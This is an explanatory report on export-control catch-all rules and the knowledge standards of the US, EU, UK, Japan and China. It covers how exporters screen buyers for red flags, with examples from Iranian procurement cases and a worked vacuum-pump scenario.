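# How Exporters Screen and Report Suspicious Buyers, and Whether Vendors Could Do the Same for AI-Run Buyers

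## Why suppliers are asked to watch their buyers

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a licence, or government permission, before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, away from countries and groups they consider dangerous. Finished arms are easier to control because they are recognisable as weapons whoever orders them. But much of what a weapons programme buys is ordinary industrial equipment, and officials could not list all of it in advance. Governments have therefore made sellers responsible for part of the monitoring. A company that sells valves or machine tools has to consider who is buying them and why, and in some countries it has to tell the authorities if a purchase seems suspicious.

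### Items, lists and licences

A dual-use item has both civilian and military or weapons uses. Carbon fibre, for example, has many industrial applications but is also used in the rotors of gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Governments put the most sensitive dual-use items on a control list, which means they need an export licence because of what they are. The US list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems, and each entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, 2020). Many entries set a technical threshold, so a high grade of a material may need a licence when a lower grade does not.

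An exporter applying for a licence describes the item, its destination, the end user (who will finally hold it) and the end use (what they will do with it). In the United States, the application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS has nine days to act on it or refer it to other departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. The whole process, including any disputes, should take no more than 90 days. European Union licences vary more in scope. Some cover a single end user, others cover several items and countries, and general authorisations cover exports to a set of trusted destinations, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the current EU rules.

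Export control lists cover only a small part of trade. Nilsson (2000), a Commerce Department policy analyst, said in the speech *"Catch All" Controls* that over 95 percent of US exports were not on the control list. The number of individual licences US officials processed also fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999, because the government dropped many controls as the Cold War ended.

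### Who handles an order

In 2011 a Finnish manufacturer agreed to sell a frequency converter, a device that can supply power to gas centrifuges, to an engineering company in Pakistan. A freight forwarder, the kind of firm that arranges transport and paperwork, then asked for the air waybill to be changed to name a company in Tehran as the recipient. Nobody told the manufacturer. Customs officers in Dubai eventually impounded the shipment because its documents did not match, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.N. Panel Reports "Drastic" Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement*. This was an attempted diversion, the trade term for moving an item from its declared buyer to a forbidden one, and it came after the manufacturer had decided to sell.

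Many sales also pass through a distributor, which buys from the maker and resells, so the maker may never deal with the final customer. In government, licensing and enforcement are separate jobs. In the United States, BIS licenses dual-use goods, the State Department licenses arms, and the Treasury administers sanctions-related restrictions. BIS has its own investigators in an Office of Export Enforcement, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice handle criminal cases. Officials at these agencies ordinarily don't talk to the customer before the seller does.

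### What lists miss, and the first catch-all controls

An export control list can fail because governments remove the wrong item from it. On 1 July 1990 Cocom, the committee through which Japan, Australia and most NATO countries coordinated their export controls, dropped thirty categories of equipment from its list. Almost all of them could be used to make nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, according to *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, testimony by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks such trade. One category was skull furnaces, a type of industrial furnace, and a consignment of them was already in crates for Iraq. US officials believed the furnaces would have given Iraq an excellent production line for bomb and missile parts. Because the furnaces no longer needed a licence, the White House had to intervene at the last minute to stop the shipment.

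The larger problem was equipment too ordinary to have been seriously considered for a control list. In the years before the 1991 Gulf War and during it, US officials discovered that Iraq had been using low-level dual-use items to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Listing every such item would have meant licensing a large share of normal industrial trade, just when the government was trying to license less of it.

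The US responded with a catch-all control, a rule that requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its end user or end use. The White House (1990) announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative that December, extending licensing to any export that might be related to developing missiles or chemical or biological weapons. This was the first broad US catch-all, but the White House noted in the same announcement that exporters already needed licences for items that might go into nuclear weapons. Nilsson dates that narrower rule to the early 1980s.

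The regulations followed in March 1991 and applied when exporters "know or are informed" that they would be assisting a foreign weapons programme, in the words of the White House (1991). Countries' laws differ on how much a company has to know before the duty begins. Under all catch-alls, the decisive facts concern the buyer, and the exporter has to find them out. US exporters objected that they could not tell which buyers worried the government. Officials quickly took back part of that burden by creating a procedure for informing a company, by letter or public notice, that a particular buyer or transaction was a problem.

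### How the idea spread

The European Union's first common rules on dual-use exports, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994), included a catch-all for unlisted goods. An exporter needed a licence for such goods if the authorities had told it that they might be for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for the missiles that carry them. If the exporter knew of such a purpose, it had to notify the authorities, who would decide whether to require a licence. Member states could also require notification when an exporter only had grounds for suspicion. Under the US rule, an exporter that knew of such a purpose had to apply for a licence if it wanted to go ahead, but it could instead drop the sale without notifying anyone.

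Later EU rules covered more purposes. A regulation from the Council of the European Union (2000) added military uses in countries under an arms embargo. According to EUR-Lex's summary, the current rules also cover surveillance technology likely to be used for internal repression.

The supplier regimes adopted catch-alls later. These regimes are informal groups of exporting states that agree on common lists and guidelines, which each member then puts into its own law. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, adopted a catch-all in 2002. Anthony (2003), in *Supply-side measures*, identifies it as the first by any of the regimes and doubts that the group would have adopted it if EU law had not already contained one. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, adopted a statement on unlisted items in 2003. The Nuclear Suppliers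 Group agreed on a catch-all at its 2004 meeting in Göteborg, according to its *Are there provisions to control items that are not listed*.

All of this bound only the members of each group, which numbered between 33 and 40 at the start of 2003, so a buyer could still turn to suppliers in other countries. In April 2004, after the discovery of the black-market nuclear network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* obliged every state to have effective export controls, including controls on end users, with penalties for breaking them. It also called on states to find ways to "work with and inform industry" about these obligations.

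The resolution prescribes no control list, as a WTO guide to export rules notes, and leaves each state to choose its own. It defines the "related materials" that states must control as those covered by treaties and multilateral arrangements or by national lists. A state could apparently satisfy that wording without a catch-all control on unlisted goods. But the resolution did make export control a universal duty, and it gave governments everywhere a reason to talk to their companies.

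### What Iran was buying

The best-known evidence that the gap matters is the *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2013), by the eight-member UN panel that monitored sanctions on Iran. All the nuclear-related cases the panel investigated in the year to mid-2013 involved items outside the lists that the sanctions resolution relied on. The largest case involved 1,767 valves for a heavy water reactor being built at Arak, of which 1,163 reportedly arrived. Others involved stainless steel bellows, industrial controllers and lead-acid batteries of a type that could keep an enrichment plant running through a power cut. One government told the panel that Iran's buyers were focusing less on listed goods than on other dual-use items that its programmes badly needed.

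The word "all" here covers only cases that governments chose to report. Only four of the reports the experts investigated that year concerned procurement, though some of these contained several seizures. The finding also means only that each case involved at least some unlisted items, which is how *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade*, a 2013 Arms Control Association article by Daniel Salisbury of King's College London, restates it. One shipment of carbon fibre did meet the control threshold, according to the authorities in Bahrain who seized it, although the experts could not confirm its grade. The following year's report, UN Panel of Experts (2014), looked at a larger set of more than two dozen cases, most of them attempts to buy dual-use items, and found that most of those items fell below the control thresholds.

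The finding does not show that lists are useless, since Iran may have been buying below the thresholds because listed goods had become hard to get. Either way, a list will not catch the remaining trade.

The purpose of this trade is also hard to prove. The experts had documents tying the valve order to the reactor, and concluded that Iran had violated the sanctions. They could reach no conclusion about the bellows and the controllers, because both had plenty of legitimate uses. If UN investigators could not settle the question with the goods in custody, a sales office working from an email often won't either. One can reasonably ask the office only to notice something odd.

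### Why the seller

The argument for relying on suppliers starts from Fuhrmann's observation in *Industry and Nonproliferation* (2006) that weapons programmes buy sensitive technologies, on the open or black market, rather than steal them. If so, there is always a seller, who knows better than an official who normally orders the product, in what quantities and for what sort of machine. Nilsson gives the example of a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer. The UN Panel of Experts heard of similar real cases, in which an Iranian construction company wanted a large quantity of carbon fibre and a trading company known mainly for household products wanted high grades of it. Either request might look routine on a customs form.

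The seller also sees the request early, because a buyer usually has to ask about price and specification before placing an order. For unlisted goods this may be the only warning anyone gets, because an exporter who foresees no weapons use often does not have to apply for a licence, and then the government does not see the deal beforehand. In 2012 a subsidiary of a leading carbon fibre producer reported several suspicious inquiries for tons of material suitable for centrifuges. Another firm received an end-user certificate, in which a buyer declares what the goods are for, and quickly judged it suspect. Its wording turned out to have come from a government website.

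For some products, only a few sellers need to be persuaded to watch their buyers. The Arms Control Association article recommends starting with "choke-point" items, such as corrosion-resistant alloys and vacuum components, which only a few specialist firms produce and a weapons programme would struggle to make itself. The Iranian buyers preferred well-known manufacturers, but when German authorities began to scrutinise the valve orders, the purchasing agent responded by having some of the valves made in a third country.

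The supplier does not know the buyer's connections. The bellows were addressed to an individual in Tehran, at the same address as a company that several governments associated with Iran's enrichment sites. A manufacturer might have found the match with an internet search, but would have had no particular reason to know what it meant. Sometimes a different business notices first. An attempt to buy valves through Sweden came to light because two banks had reported suspicious transactions by the purchasing agent's company.

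### The cost of noticing

The arrangement is weak because it asks companies to look for reasons to turn away their own customers. Refusing an order loses revenue immediately, while the harm it may have prevented is distant and usually invisible. Watching for suspicious buyers also costs money for staff, training and screening software. In a 2009 British government survey of more than 500 exporters, cited in the Arms Control Association article, 82 percent put compliance costs at between 1 and 10 percent of revenue, and another 12 percent put them higher. The firms that make the most sought-after components are often small. Some also fear that reporting an inquiry will invite prosecution, even if they never filled the order.

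Catch-all rules give exporters an incentive to ask fewer questions, because a company that knows less may have fewer duties. US law tries to prevent this by treating a reason to believe as a form of knowledge, but someone still has to show that the exporter had such a reason. Sellers can also end up knowing less through commercial habit, with no bad intent. In several of the Iranian cases, the buyer purchased "ex works", meaning it collected the goods at the factory and handled the shipping and any export licence itself. Sellers like these terms because they save work, but they then learn less about where the goods go.

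Governments have faced a similar conflict. Until 1985, the same US agency promoted exports and licensed dual-use exports, and the Reagan administration separated the two functions. A company cannot separate sales and compliance as fully, because the same revenue pays for both.

But firms also face pressure to screen buyers carefully. Violations can bring prison sentences and large fines, and *Antiproliferation* (Stewart, 2012) treats legal, financial and reputational risk as things a firm must manage for itself. Large aerospace and defence companies, often the best customers of small specialist firms, could also make careful screening a condition of doing business. These pressures work on companies that expect to stay in business and have a reputation to protect. They have much less effect on a trader reselling surplus carbon fibre online at below market price, a market the UN Panel of Experts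 had also been hearing about.

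## Deciding whether a catch-all control applies

A manufacturer whose product is on no control list can usually export it without a licence, but must first rule out a catch-all control. Whether one applies depends on what the buyer will do with the item, whether the law restricts that buyer, whether the government has sent a notice about the deal, and what the exporter knows. The exporter's knowledge causes most of the difficulty. Under most of these rules, an exporter needs a licence because of a forbidden end use only once it knows about that use or an official points it out.

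### Forbidden end uses in US law

The American catch-alls are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, the dual-use rules that BIS administers. Broadly, the regulations cover anything in the United States, anything made there, wherever it is now, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. A Dutch dealer reselling an American pump therefore has to comply with US law as well as EU law. BIS tells exporters to read all the prohibitions in Part 744 before deciding which ones fit a shipment. If several fit, the exporter has to meet the requirements of each.

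The nuclear rule is a good example of the weapons controls. It applies to any item that the exporter knows will go "directly or indirectly" into certain activities, according to *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. These activities include work on nuclear explosives, and on reactors and similar facilities that do not accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also include enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and producing heavy water, whether or not inspectors have access. Some countries, mostly close US allies, are exempt.

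Parallel rules cover missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Others cover supercomputers and advanced chipmaking. Since November 2026, another rule has covered chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The military rules vary more by country. According to BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, an exporter needs a licence for any item it knows is for military use in Russia or Belarus. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the rule covers only items on a supplementary list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, a copy of that list, begins with depleted uranium in shipments of more than a tonne. "Military end users" include the armed services, the national police, and any company whose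 activities are intended to support military end uses.

A separate rule, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, again covers every item. Under these two rules alone, an American firm could sell office chairs to an ordinary Chinese army unit without a licence, but would need one to sell them to the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

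### Restricted buyers and the companies they own

For some buyers, the end use hardly affects whether an exporter needs a licence. The Entity List names foreign parties that US officials have reasonable cause to believe are involved, or might become involved, in activities contrary to national security or foreign policy interests. Each entry specifies which items need a licence, and an exporter needs one to supply those items to the listed party even if the order looks harmless. BIS created the list in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and has broadened it several times since.

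A listed company can try to avoid the restrictions by setting up another company. BIS has traditionally applied a listing to a company's branches in the same country, but not to a legally distinct subsidiary unless it listed the subsidiary too. In September 2025, BIS tried to prevent this with the Affiliates Rule, published as *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The rule would automatically apply the same restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. Their stakes would be combined, so two listed firms holding 30 and 20 percent would be enough. The rule also covered companies owned by parties on the separate Military End-User List and by certain people and firms under Treasury sanctions. BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury, which has long applied it to sanctioned parties.

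The rule applied regardless of what the exporter knew. Exporters had a duty to find out who owned the other parties to a deal, and were strictly liable for getting it wrong, even by honest mistake. An exporter that knew a party had a listed owner, but could not tell how large that owner's stake was, had to find out, apply for a licence or find an exception that applied. BIS acknowledged that this would take more work than checking names, especially for privately held companies. The government's combined screening list would also no longer include everyone subject to restrictions.

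The Affiliates Rule is not in force as of early December 2026. It applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) attributes the suspension to trade negotiations with China. A few days before the suspension was due to end, BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The rule will now return on 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries.

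Until then, the older approach applies, and BIS has to list subsidiaries one at a time. It does not seem to have listed many recently. Miller & Chevalier found no additions to the Entity List in the first half of 2026.

### When the government sends a notice

An "is informed" notice from BIS creates a licence requirement regardless of what the exporter knew. It is one of several kinds of letter BIS sends about particular deals. Under the nuclear rule, officials can issue one only if they see an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a forbidden activity. They can give the notice orally, but must follow it in writing within two working days. If the goods are already in transit, the exporter must stop the shipment until it gets a licence.

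BIS can also widen a rule by sending a notice. The military control on China normally covers only the items on the supplementary list, but BIS can use a notice to require a licence for something else. Under the regulations, the absence of a notice does not excuse an exporter who knows about a forbidden end use, and officials may never have heard of the deal.

### What counts as knowledge

Part 772 of the US regulations defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning the facts. The same definition applies where a rule says "know", "reason to know" or "reason to believe".

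Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, trace this wording to US anti-bribery law, which has used it since 1988. The export regulations adopted it in 1996. The paper describes a bribery case in which all the evidence of high probability was circumstantial. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state, especially in its privatisations. He had seen press reports alleging that his business partner was corrupt, and he had put shell companies between himself and that partner. Carlson and Huneke expect BIS to build export cases in the same way, using its published lists of warning signs as evidence of what a company must have realised. Both advise companies on this risk, Carlson as a consultant and Huneke as a defence lawyer, so they may be inclined to stress it, but the definition does seem to allow such cases.

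An exporter might stop selling to a newly listed customer and send the same goods to the customer's unlisted subsidiary instead. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, selling to the subsidiary may not in itself require a licence. But if the exporter realises that the goods will probably end up with the parent, it may already have the knowledge that makes the sale unlawful.

The regulations don't set a threshold for "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not". BIS said this would not change its policy, because companies already treated anything more likely than not as highly probable. The definition that Carlson and Huneke quoted two decades later still had the old wording. An exporter who thinks a weapons use is slightly more likely than not should probably assume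 that BIS would treat that as knowledge, although a court might read "high" as requiring a greater probability.

### Article 4 of the EU regulation

EU law starts from the government's knowledge. Under Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if its national authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for one of three purposes:

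- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them;
- military use in a country under an arms embargo, which includes equipment for factories that make military goods;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU without permission.

As under the 1994 rules, an exporter who is aware of such a purpose without being told must notify the authority but, unlike in the United States, does not automatically need a licence.

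"Aware" also seems to require more than the American "know". The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on surveillance technology, quoted by WorldECR (2024), say being aware "implies that the exporter has positive knowledge of the intended misuse". A mere possibility of misuse is not enough, as Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for cybersurveillance exporters* also notes, though the guidelines add that an exporter cannot just be passive. The guidelines interpret Article 5 of the regulation, which covers surveillance goods, so they bear on Article 4 only by analogy, but the two articles use the same word for a very similar duty. The American regulations take the opposite approach. A footnote to the nuclear rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* (2012) says knowledge there "encompasses more than positive knowledge".

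Member states can close much of this gap by requiring a licence whenever an exporter has grounds for suspecting a forbidden use. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), fifteen of the 27 do so, including Italy, Austria and Sweden. Eleven do not, including Germany, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland. In Belgium, Flanders and Wallonia have the rule, but the note records none for Brussels. An exporter in Antwerp may therefore need a licence on suspicion alone when a competitor in Rotterdam does not.

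### The United Kingdom, Japan and China

The United Kingdom kept an earlier version of the EU rules for Great Britain after Brexit and added its own suspicion test for weapons of mass destruction. The current EU regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland, according to the British government's notice to exporters *NTE 2021/12* (2021). Japan and China have separate systems.

| Country | Trigger | Scope | Required mental state |
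|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (Great Britain) | A government notice, or the exporter's own awareness or suspicion | Weapons of mass destruction and missiles; military use in embargoed destinations; parts for illegally exported military goods | None after a notice. An aware exporter must notify. For weapons of mass destruction, grounds for suspicion are enough unless reasonable inquiries have satisfied the exporter |
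| Japan (revised October 2025) | A notice from the trade ministry, or signs of a forbidden end use or end user | Most goods for weapons of mass destruction; for conventional weapons, the range of goods depends on the destination | None after a notice. Otherwise, what the exporter has learned from the contract, other documents or the buyer |
| China (Export Control Law, 2020) | A government notice, or the exporter's own knowledge of a risk | Weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems; terrorism; any danger to national security or interests | None after a notice. Otherwise, the exporter knows or should know |

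Before Japan's revision, exporters selling to most countries had to consider whether their goods could be used for conventional weapons only if the ministry notified them. They now have to check the end use and end user themselves for a set of sensitive items. The ministry can also send notices about exports to trusted partners such as the United States and Germany, which were previously exempt, if it suspects the goods will be sent on to another country.

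China's test is the broadest of the three. "National security or interests" could include almost anything, and "should know" covers an exporter who missed something obvious without deliberately avoiding it.

### An order for a vacuum pump

Suppose manufacturers in Ohio, Antwerp and Rotterdam all make the same industrial vacuum pump, which is on no control list. A trading company asks each of them for one and says its customer is a food-packaging firm. The trading company is based in a country that is under no embargo but isn't on the American list of exempt countries. Neither the trading company nor its customer is on a restricted list, and no government has sent a notice. None of the manufacturers needs a licence. In its know-your-customer guidance, BIS says that without warning signs an exporter can rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to check it.

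The trading company then raises the order to thirty pumps, though the packaging firm appears to have only one small plant. The Ohio manufacturer now has a duty to ask about the order, because the quantity doesn't fit the customer. It may still not need a licence, since an odd quantity is hardly evidence of a nuclear programme and the trading company could be stocking up for other customers. The Antwerp manufacturer has to decide whether it has grounds for suspecting a weapons use in particular, and could reasonably conclude that it doesn't yet. The Rotterdam manufacturer has no duty under Article 4 yet.

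Next, the buyer asks whether the pump's seals can withstand uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas that enrichment centrifuges process, and describes this as a general technical question. A food packager has no use for the answer, so the Ohio manufacturer would struggle to deny that it was aware of a high probability of nuclear use. It has to get a licence or drop the sale. The Antwerp manufacturer also needs a licence, because it now clearly has grounds for suspicion. The Rotterdam manufacturer can argue that it has no positive knowledge of a weapons use, and on a strict reading of "aware" it could lawfully ship the pumps. That would be alarming, but a sensible company would call the authorities anyway, and they could then require a licence by sending it a notice.

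If the buyer now admits that the pumps are for an enrichment plant, but shows convincing evidence that the plant makes fuel for civilian reactors under international inspection, US and EU law differ again. The American rule covers enrichment whether or not inspectors are present, so the Ohio manufacturer still needs a licence. Article 4 requires a connection with nuclear weapons, so neither European manufacturer needs a licence under it if the evidence removes any suspicion of one. If the buyer's documents instead show that the plant is part of a weapons programme, both European manufacturers are aware of that connection and must notify their authorities. The American catch-all doesn't require the Ohio manufacturer to tell anyone if it declines the sale.

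Ownership could change the American answer much earlier. Suppose a company on the Entity List owns 60 percent of the trading company. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the Ohio manufacturer can treat the trader as unlisted if it has no reason to think the pumps will go to the parent. If the rule returns in January 2027 and the parent's entry covers such goods, even the original order for one pump would need a licence. The manufacturer would be liable for shipping without one even if it had never heard of the parent.

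### Whether a knowledge test rewards ignorance

The pump example suggests that a manufacturer could avoid these duties by selling through a web form with no space for questions, because it would then never receive the message about uranium hexafluoride. This incentive to ask fewer questions puts careful competitors at a disadvantage.

The standard reply is that wilful avoidance counts as knowledge. In its guidance, BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by having sales staff tell customers not to discuss the end use. Such a policy would not protect the company, and would usually count against it when BIS decided on a penalty. A company also can't easily avoid knowledge by keeping awkward facts among junior staff, because BIS can treat what an employee knows as known to the company. The Export Law Blog has criticised this part of the system, pointing out that the regulations'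 definition of knowledge doesn't specify when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. Firms can learn what to expect from the guidance, but by its own terms it does not change or interpret the regulations.

This works for exporters who deliberately look away, but much less well for those who just aren't curious. The duty to inquire arises from warning signs in information that reaches the firm in the normal course of business, and some businesses normally receive very little. A web shop that has always asked buyers of standard pumps for only a name, an address and a card number hasn't cut off any flow of information. It would be difficult to prove that the shop avoided the facts unless someone had written down why its order form was so short.

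The 2004 proposal would have gone further by treating an exporter as having knowledge if a reasonable person in its position would have concluded that the forbidden use was more likely than not, even if the exporter itself had not. In return, BIS offered exporters protection from enforcement, called a safe harbour. Before shipping, a company could report the warning signs it had found and how it had resolved them, and BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. A company that actually knew of a problem would have had no protection. The safe harbour would have given exporters a positive reason to look into doubtful orders, whereas the present rules rely mainly on the threat of penalties.

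While preparing the proposal, BIS found that 149 businesses had applied in 2003 for licences of the kind that an exporter's knowledge can trigger. That is very few for an economy the size of the United States, but the reason is unclear. Suspicious orders may be rare, and many exporters who find one probably drop the sale, as BIS assumed some would. The number would also be low if most exporters weren't looking for them.

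Strict liability would remove the advantage of ignorance, as the Affiliates Rule was meant to do for ownership, but it is harder to justify for end use. A company's ownership is usually recorded somewhere, even if the records are hard to get, while what a buyer intends to do with a pump may not be recorded at all. An exporter could ask every sensible question and still be told a convincing lie. If it were liable anyway, it might reasonably stop selling ordinary equipment to whole countries.

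## Screening an order for red flags

US law requires exporters to notice red flags, which are circumstances suggesting that an item may go to a forbidden end user, end use or destination, and to look into any they find. It doesn't require them to detect every lie, since no exporter could. *Know Your Customer Resources*, a set of BIS training slides by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, gives exporters three questions to start from: whether the customer is on a government list, whether the transaction makes sense, and whether there are any red flags. A company can organize the screening as it likes, but it makes sense to start with quick checks that don't need the buyer's help, and to question the buyer only once the seller knows enough to judge the answers.

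### BIS's list of red flags

BIS publishes its examples of red flags in its know-your-customer guidance (*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*). There were 29 at the start of 2026. BIS numbers them roughly in the order it added them, so they are easier to follow when grouped by what the exporter checks.

| What the flags test | Numbers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Who the buyer is | 4, 24, 25, 29 | Little or no business background; managers or lead engineers in common with a company on the Entity List; a request for something designed for a customer now on that list; a listed owner |
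| Whether the item fits | 2, 3, 6, 13 | A small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers; chipmaking equipment is going to a country with no electronics industry; the buyer doesn't know how the product performs but wants it anyway; a country with two of a military item orders parts for a hundred |
| Payment and service | 5, 7 | Cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance; no interest in routine installation, training or maintenance |
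| Delivery | 8–11, 14 | Vague dates or remote destinations; a freight forwarder as the final destination; an odd route; packaging that doesn't suit the journey; signs that a military or space item will go on to a country under a US arms embargo |
| Final use and user | 1, 12, 21 | Reluctance to discuss the end use; evasive answers about re-export; a distributor with no factory orders equipment that suppliers normally customise for a manufacturer |
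| The item's past | 22, 23 | A request to service equipment that probably reached its owner without a required licence, or that someone has since altered for a more advanced use |
| Advanced chips and computing | 15–20, 26–28 | A chip factory orders equipment too advanced for what it makes |

The list had nineteen flags until December 2024, when BIS added eight in a rule on advanced chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The new flags applied as soon as the rule took effect on 2 December (BIS, 2024). Five of them, numbers 21 to 25, could apply to many kinds of goods besides advanced chips. BIS added flag 28, on renting out computing power to train AI models, in January 2025, and flag 29, on ownership, that September.

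BIS has suspended flag 29 along with the rest of the Affiliates Rule. Flag 28 refers to an export classification for AI model weights that BIS abolished in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains. The rule that abolished it, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also amended the part of the regulations that contains the red flags, so exporters should check the current text before citing a flag by number.

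BIS says its lists are only illustrative. It also doesn't give the flags any weights, although some are much stronger evidence than others.

### Checking names

The quickest check is against restricted-party lists. The US government combines its main lists, from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments, in a Consolidated Screening List that it updates daily, so a customer that passed last year may not pass now. The exporter should look up every party it knows of, including any distributor, freight forwarder and final customer.

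Unrelated companies often have similar names, so someone has to compare addresses and other details before treating a match as real. The consequences of a real match depend on the list. An Entity List entry creates a licence requirement, while the Unverified List, according to BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, names parties that BIS has tried to check but could not confirm are genuine.

Name checks are easy to evade. According to the Arms Control Association article, a blacklisted company is likely to change its name first. A US indictment of Li Fang Wei, a Chinese supplier to Iran's missile programme, listed 13 company names and eight personal aliases. The Treasury sanctioned the company Trans Merits and the people behind it, the Tsais, who then allegedly carried on under two other company names.

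An intermediary, such as a distributor, can be a real business with a clean record, use its own name, and still send the goods on to someone else. The Finnish maker of frequency converters could have checked its Pakistani customer's name without learning of the company in Tehran.

Exporters have asked for better lists. A representative of ISECS, a trade group, argued that the US government should make its lists as complete as possible, since it compiles them (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). That seems fair, but anyone can register a new company faster than officials can investigate it. Governments also hold back names for diplomatic reasons. In 2013, the British government gave exporters a list only for Iran because it was reluctant to speak publicly about the risks in other countries.

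Automated screening mainly helps companies handle a large volume of checks. Software can check every order against the current lists, recheck old customers when the lists change, and catch alternative spellings. Looser matching produces more false matches, however. A white paper from ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, describes systems that build these checks into order processing and log every decision, so that the company can show regulators what it did. Many mid-size firms still rely on separate tools that don't share data.

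Software can also screen the goods. The Arms Control Association article recommends that a firm's order system flag both listed items and sensitive unlisted ones as soon as an inquiry arrives. But a program can't find a connection that isn't in its data. The trade law firm ST&R, summarising BIS guidance, notes that automated screening may not be enough and that staff may have to review orders by hand.

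### Ownership and address

An exporter may not recognise a buyer's name even when it knows the company that owns the buyer. For advanced computing chips, ownership alone can create a licence requirement. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that sales to a buyer anywhere in the world require a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

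While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, ownership is only a warning sign for most other goods. When BIS issued the rule, it said that a significant minority stake held by a listed company was a red flag, as were other significant ties such as shared board members, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025). Shared board members are presumably still a red flag during the suspension. BIS also conceded that ownership is opaque in some countries and that accurate data can be hard to get.

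ST&R reports that BIS advises exporters to research a new customer more closely if its address resembles that of a restricted party or is close to an end user of concern. The same advice applies to a customer that has no website and appears in no business directory, or whose website names Entity List companies among its clients.

Each of these signs is weak on its own. Hundreds of unrelated companies can share an office tower, and a good small workshop may never have needed a website. But a trading company that opened six months ago at a listed firm's address and is run by one of that firm's engineers deserves a much closer look than a company with only one of these features.

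### Comparing the item with the buyer's business

This comparison needs someone who knows the product. A compliance officer may see nothing odd in an order for 120-volt equipment, but a sales engineer would ask why it is going to a country that uses 220 volts. The goods may be destined for somewhere else. Quantity can be just as revealing, as with the order for thirty vacuum pumps on behalf of a food-packaging firm with one small plant.

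The comparison is harder for ordinary goods. BIS guidance summarised by ST&R lists vacuum pumps, power supplies, GPS systems, spectrometers and certain connectors among the goods that buyers for nuclear or missile programmes have sought. Nearly everyone who orders these has a good reason, so a company can't treat an order as suspicious because of the product alone.

Trading companies are especially hard to assess, because almost any product fits the business of a reseller. The seller has to compare the item with the business of the reseller's customer, if it can find out who that is. BIS treats being a reseller as a reason to research a new customer more thoroughly. Kawasaki and colleagues also advise telling the reseller how the product is classified and what restrictions apply to it, which would make it harder for the reseller to claim later that it hadn't known.

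### Payment, routing and delivery

Some buyers turn down things that an honest buyer would normally want. A company that declines installation and testing already included in the price may have its own engineers, or it may not want the seller's engineers to see where the machine is. Paying cash for something very expensive is also odd when the terms of sale call for financing.

BIS also warns freight forwarders about deals paid for or arranged by a third-country company that has no apparent connection to the transaction. A seller can apply the same test when the money arrives. In its slides, BIS also advises sellers to be wary of a forwarder that won't provide a report of the export declarations it has filed, often files them incorrectly, or uses the seller's details for filings the seller never authorised.

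ST&R also recommends researching new customers who buy ex works and leave all the shipping to a forwarder. Several of Iran's suppliers lost track of their goods after selling on these terms.

The seller learns much of this information late. It may know the payment method when it accepts the order but learn the shipping route only when the goods are ready to leave. A company that screens only when it quotes a price will miss a recipient who appears a month later, so it needs to check again before shipping.

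### Asking about the end use

Finally, the seller asks what the item is for, where the buyer will install it, and whether the buyer will resell it or send it abroad. US law doesn't require companies to ask every customer these questions. But a company that never asks them will rarely see flags 1 and 12, because buyers who aren't questioned have no reason to be reluctant or evasive.

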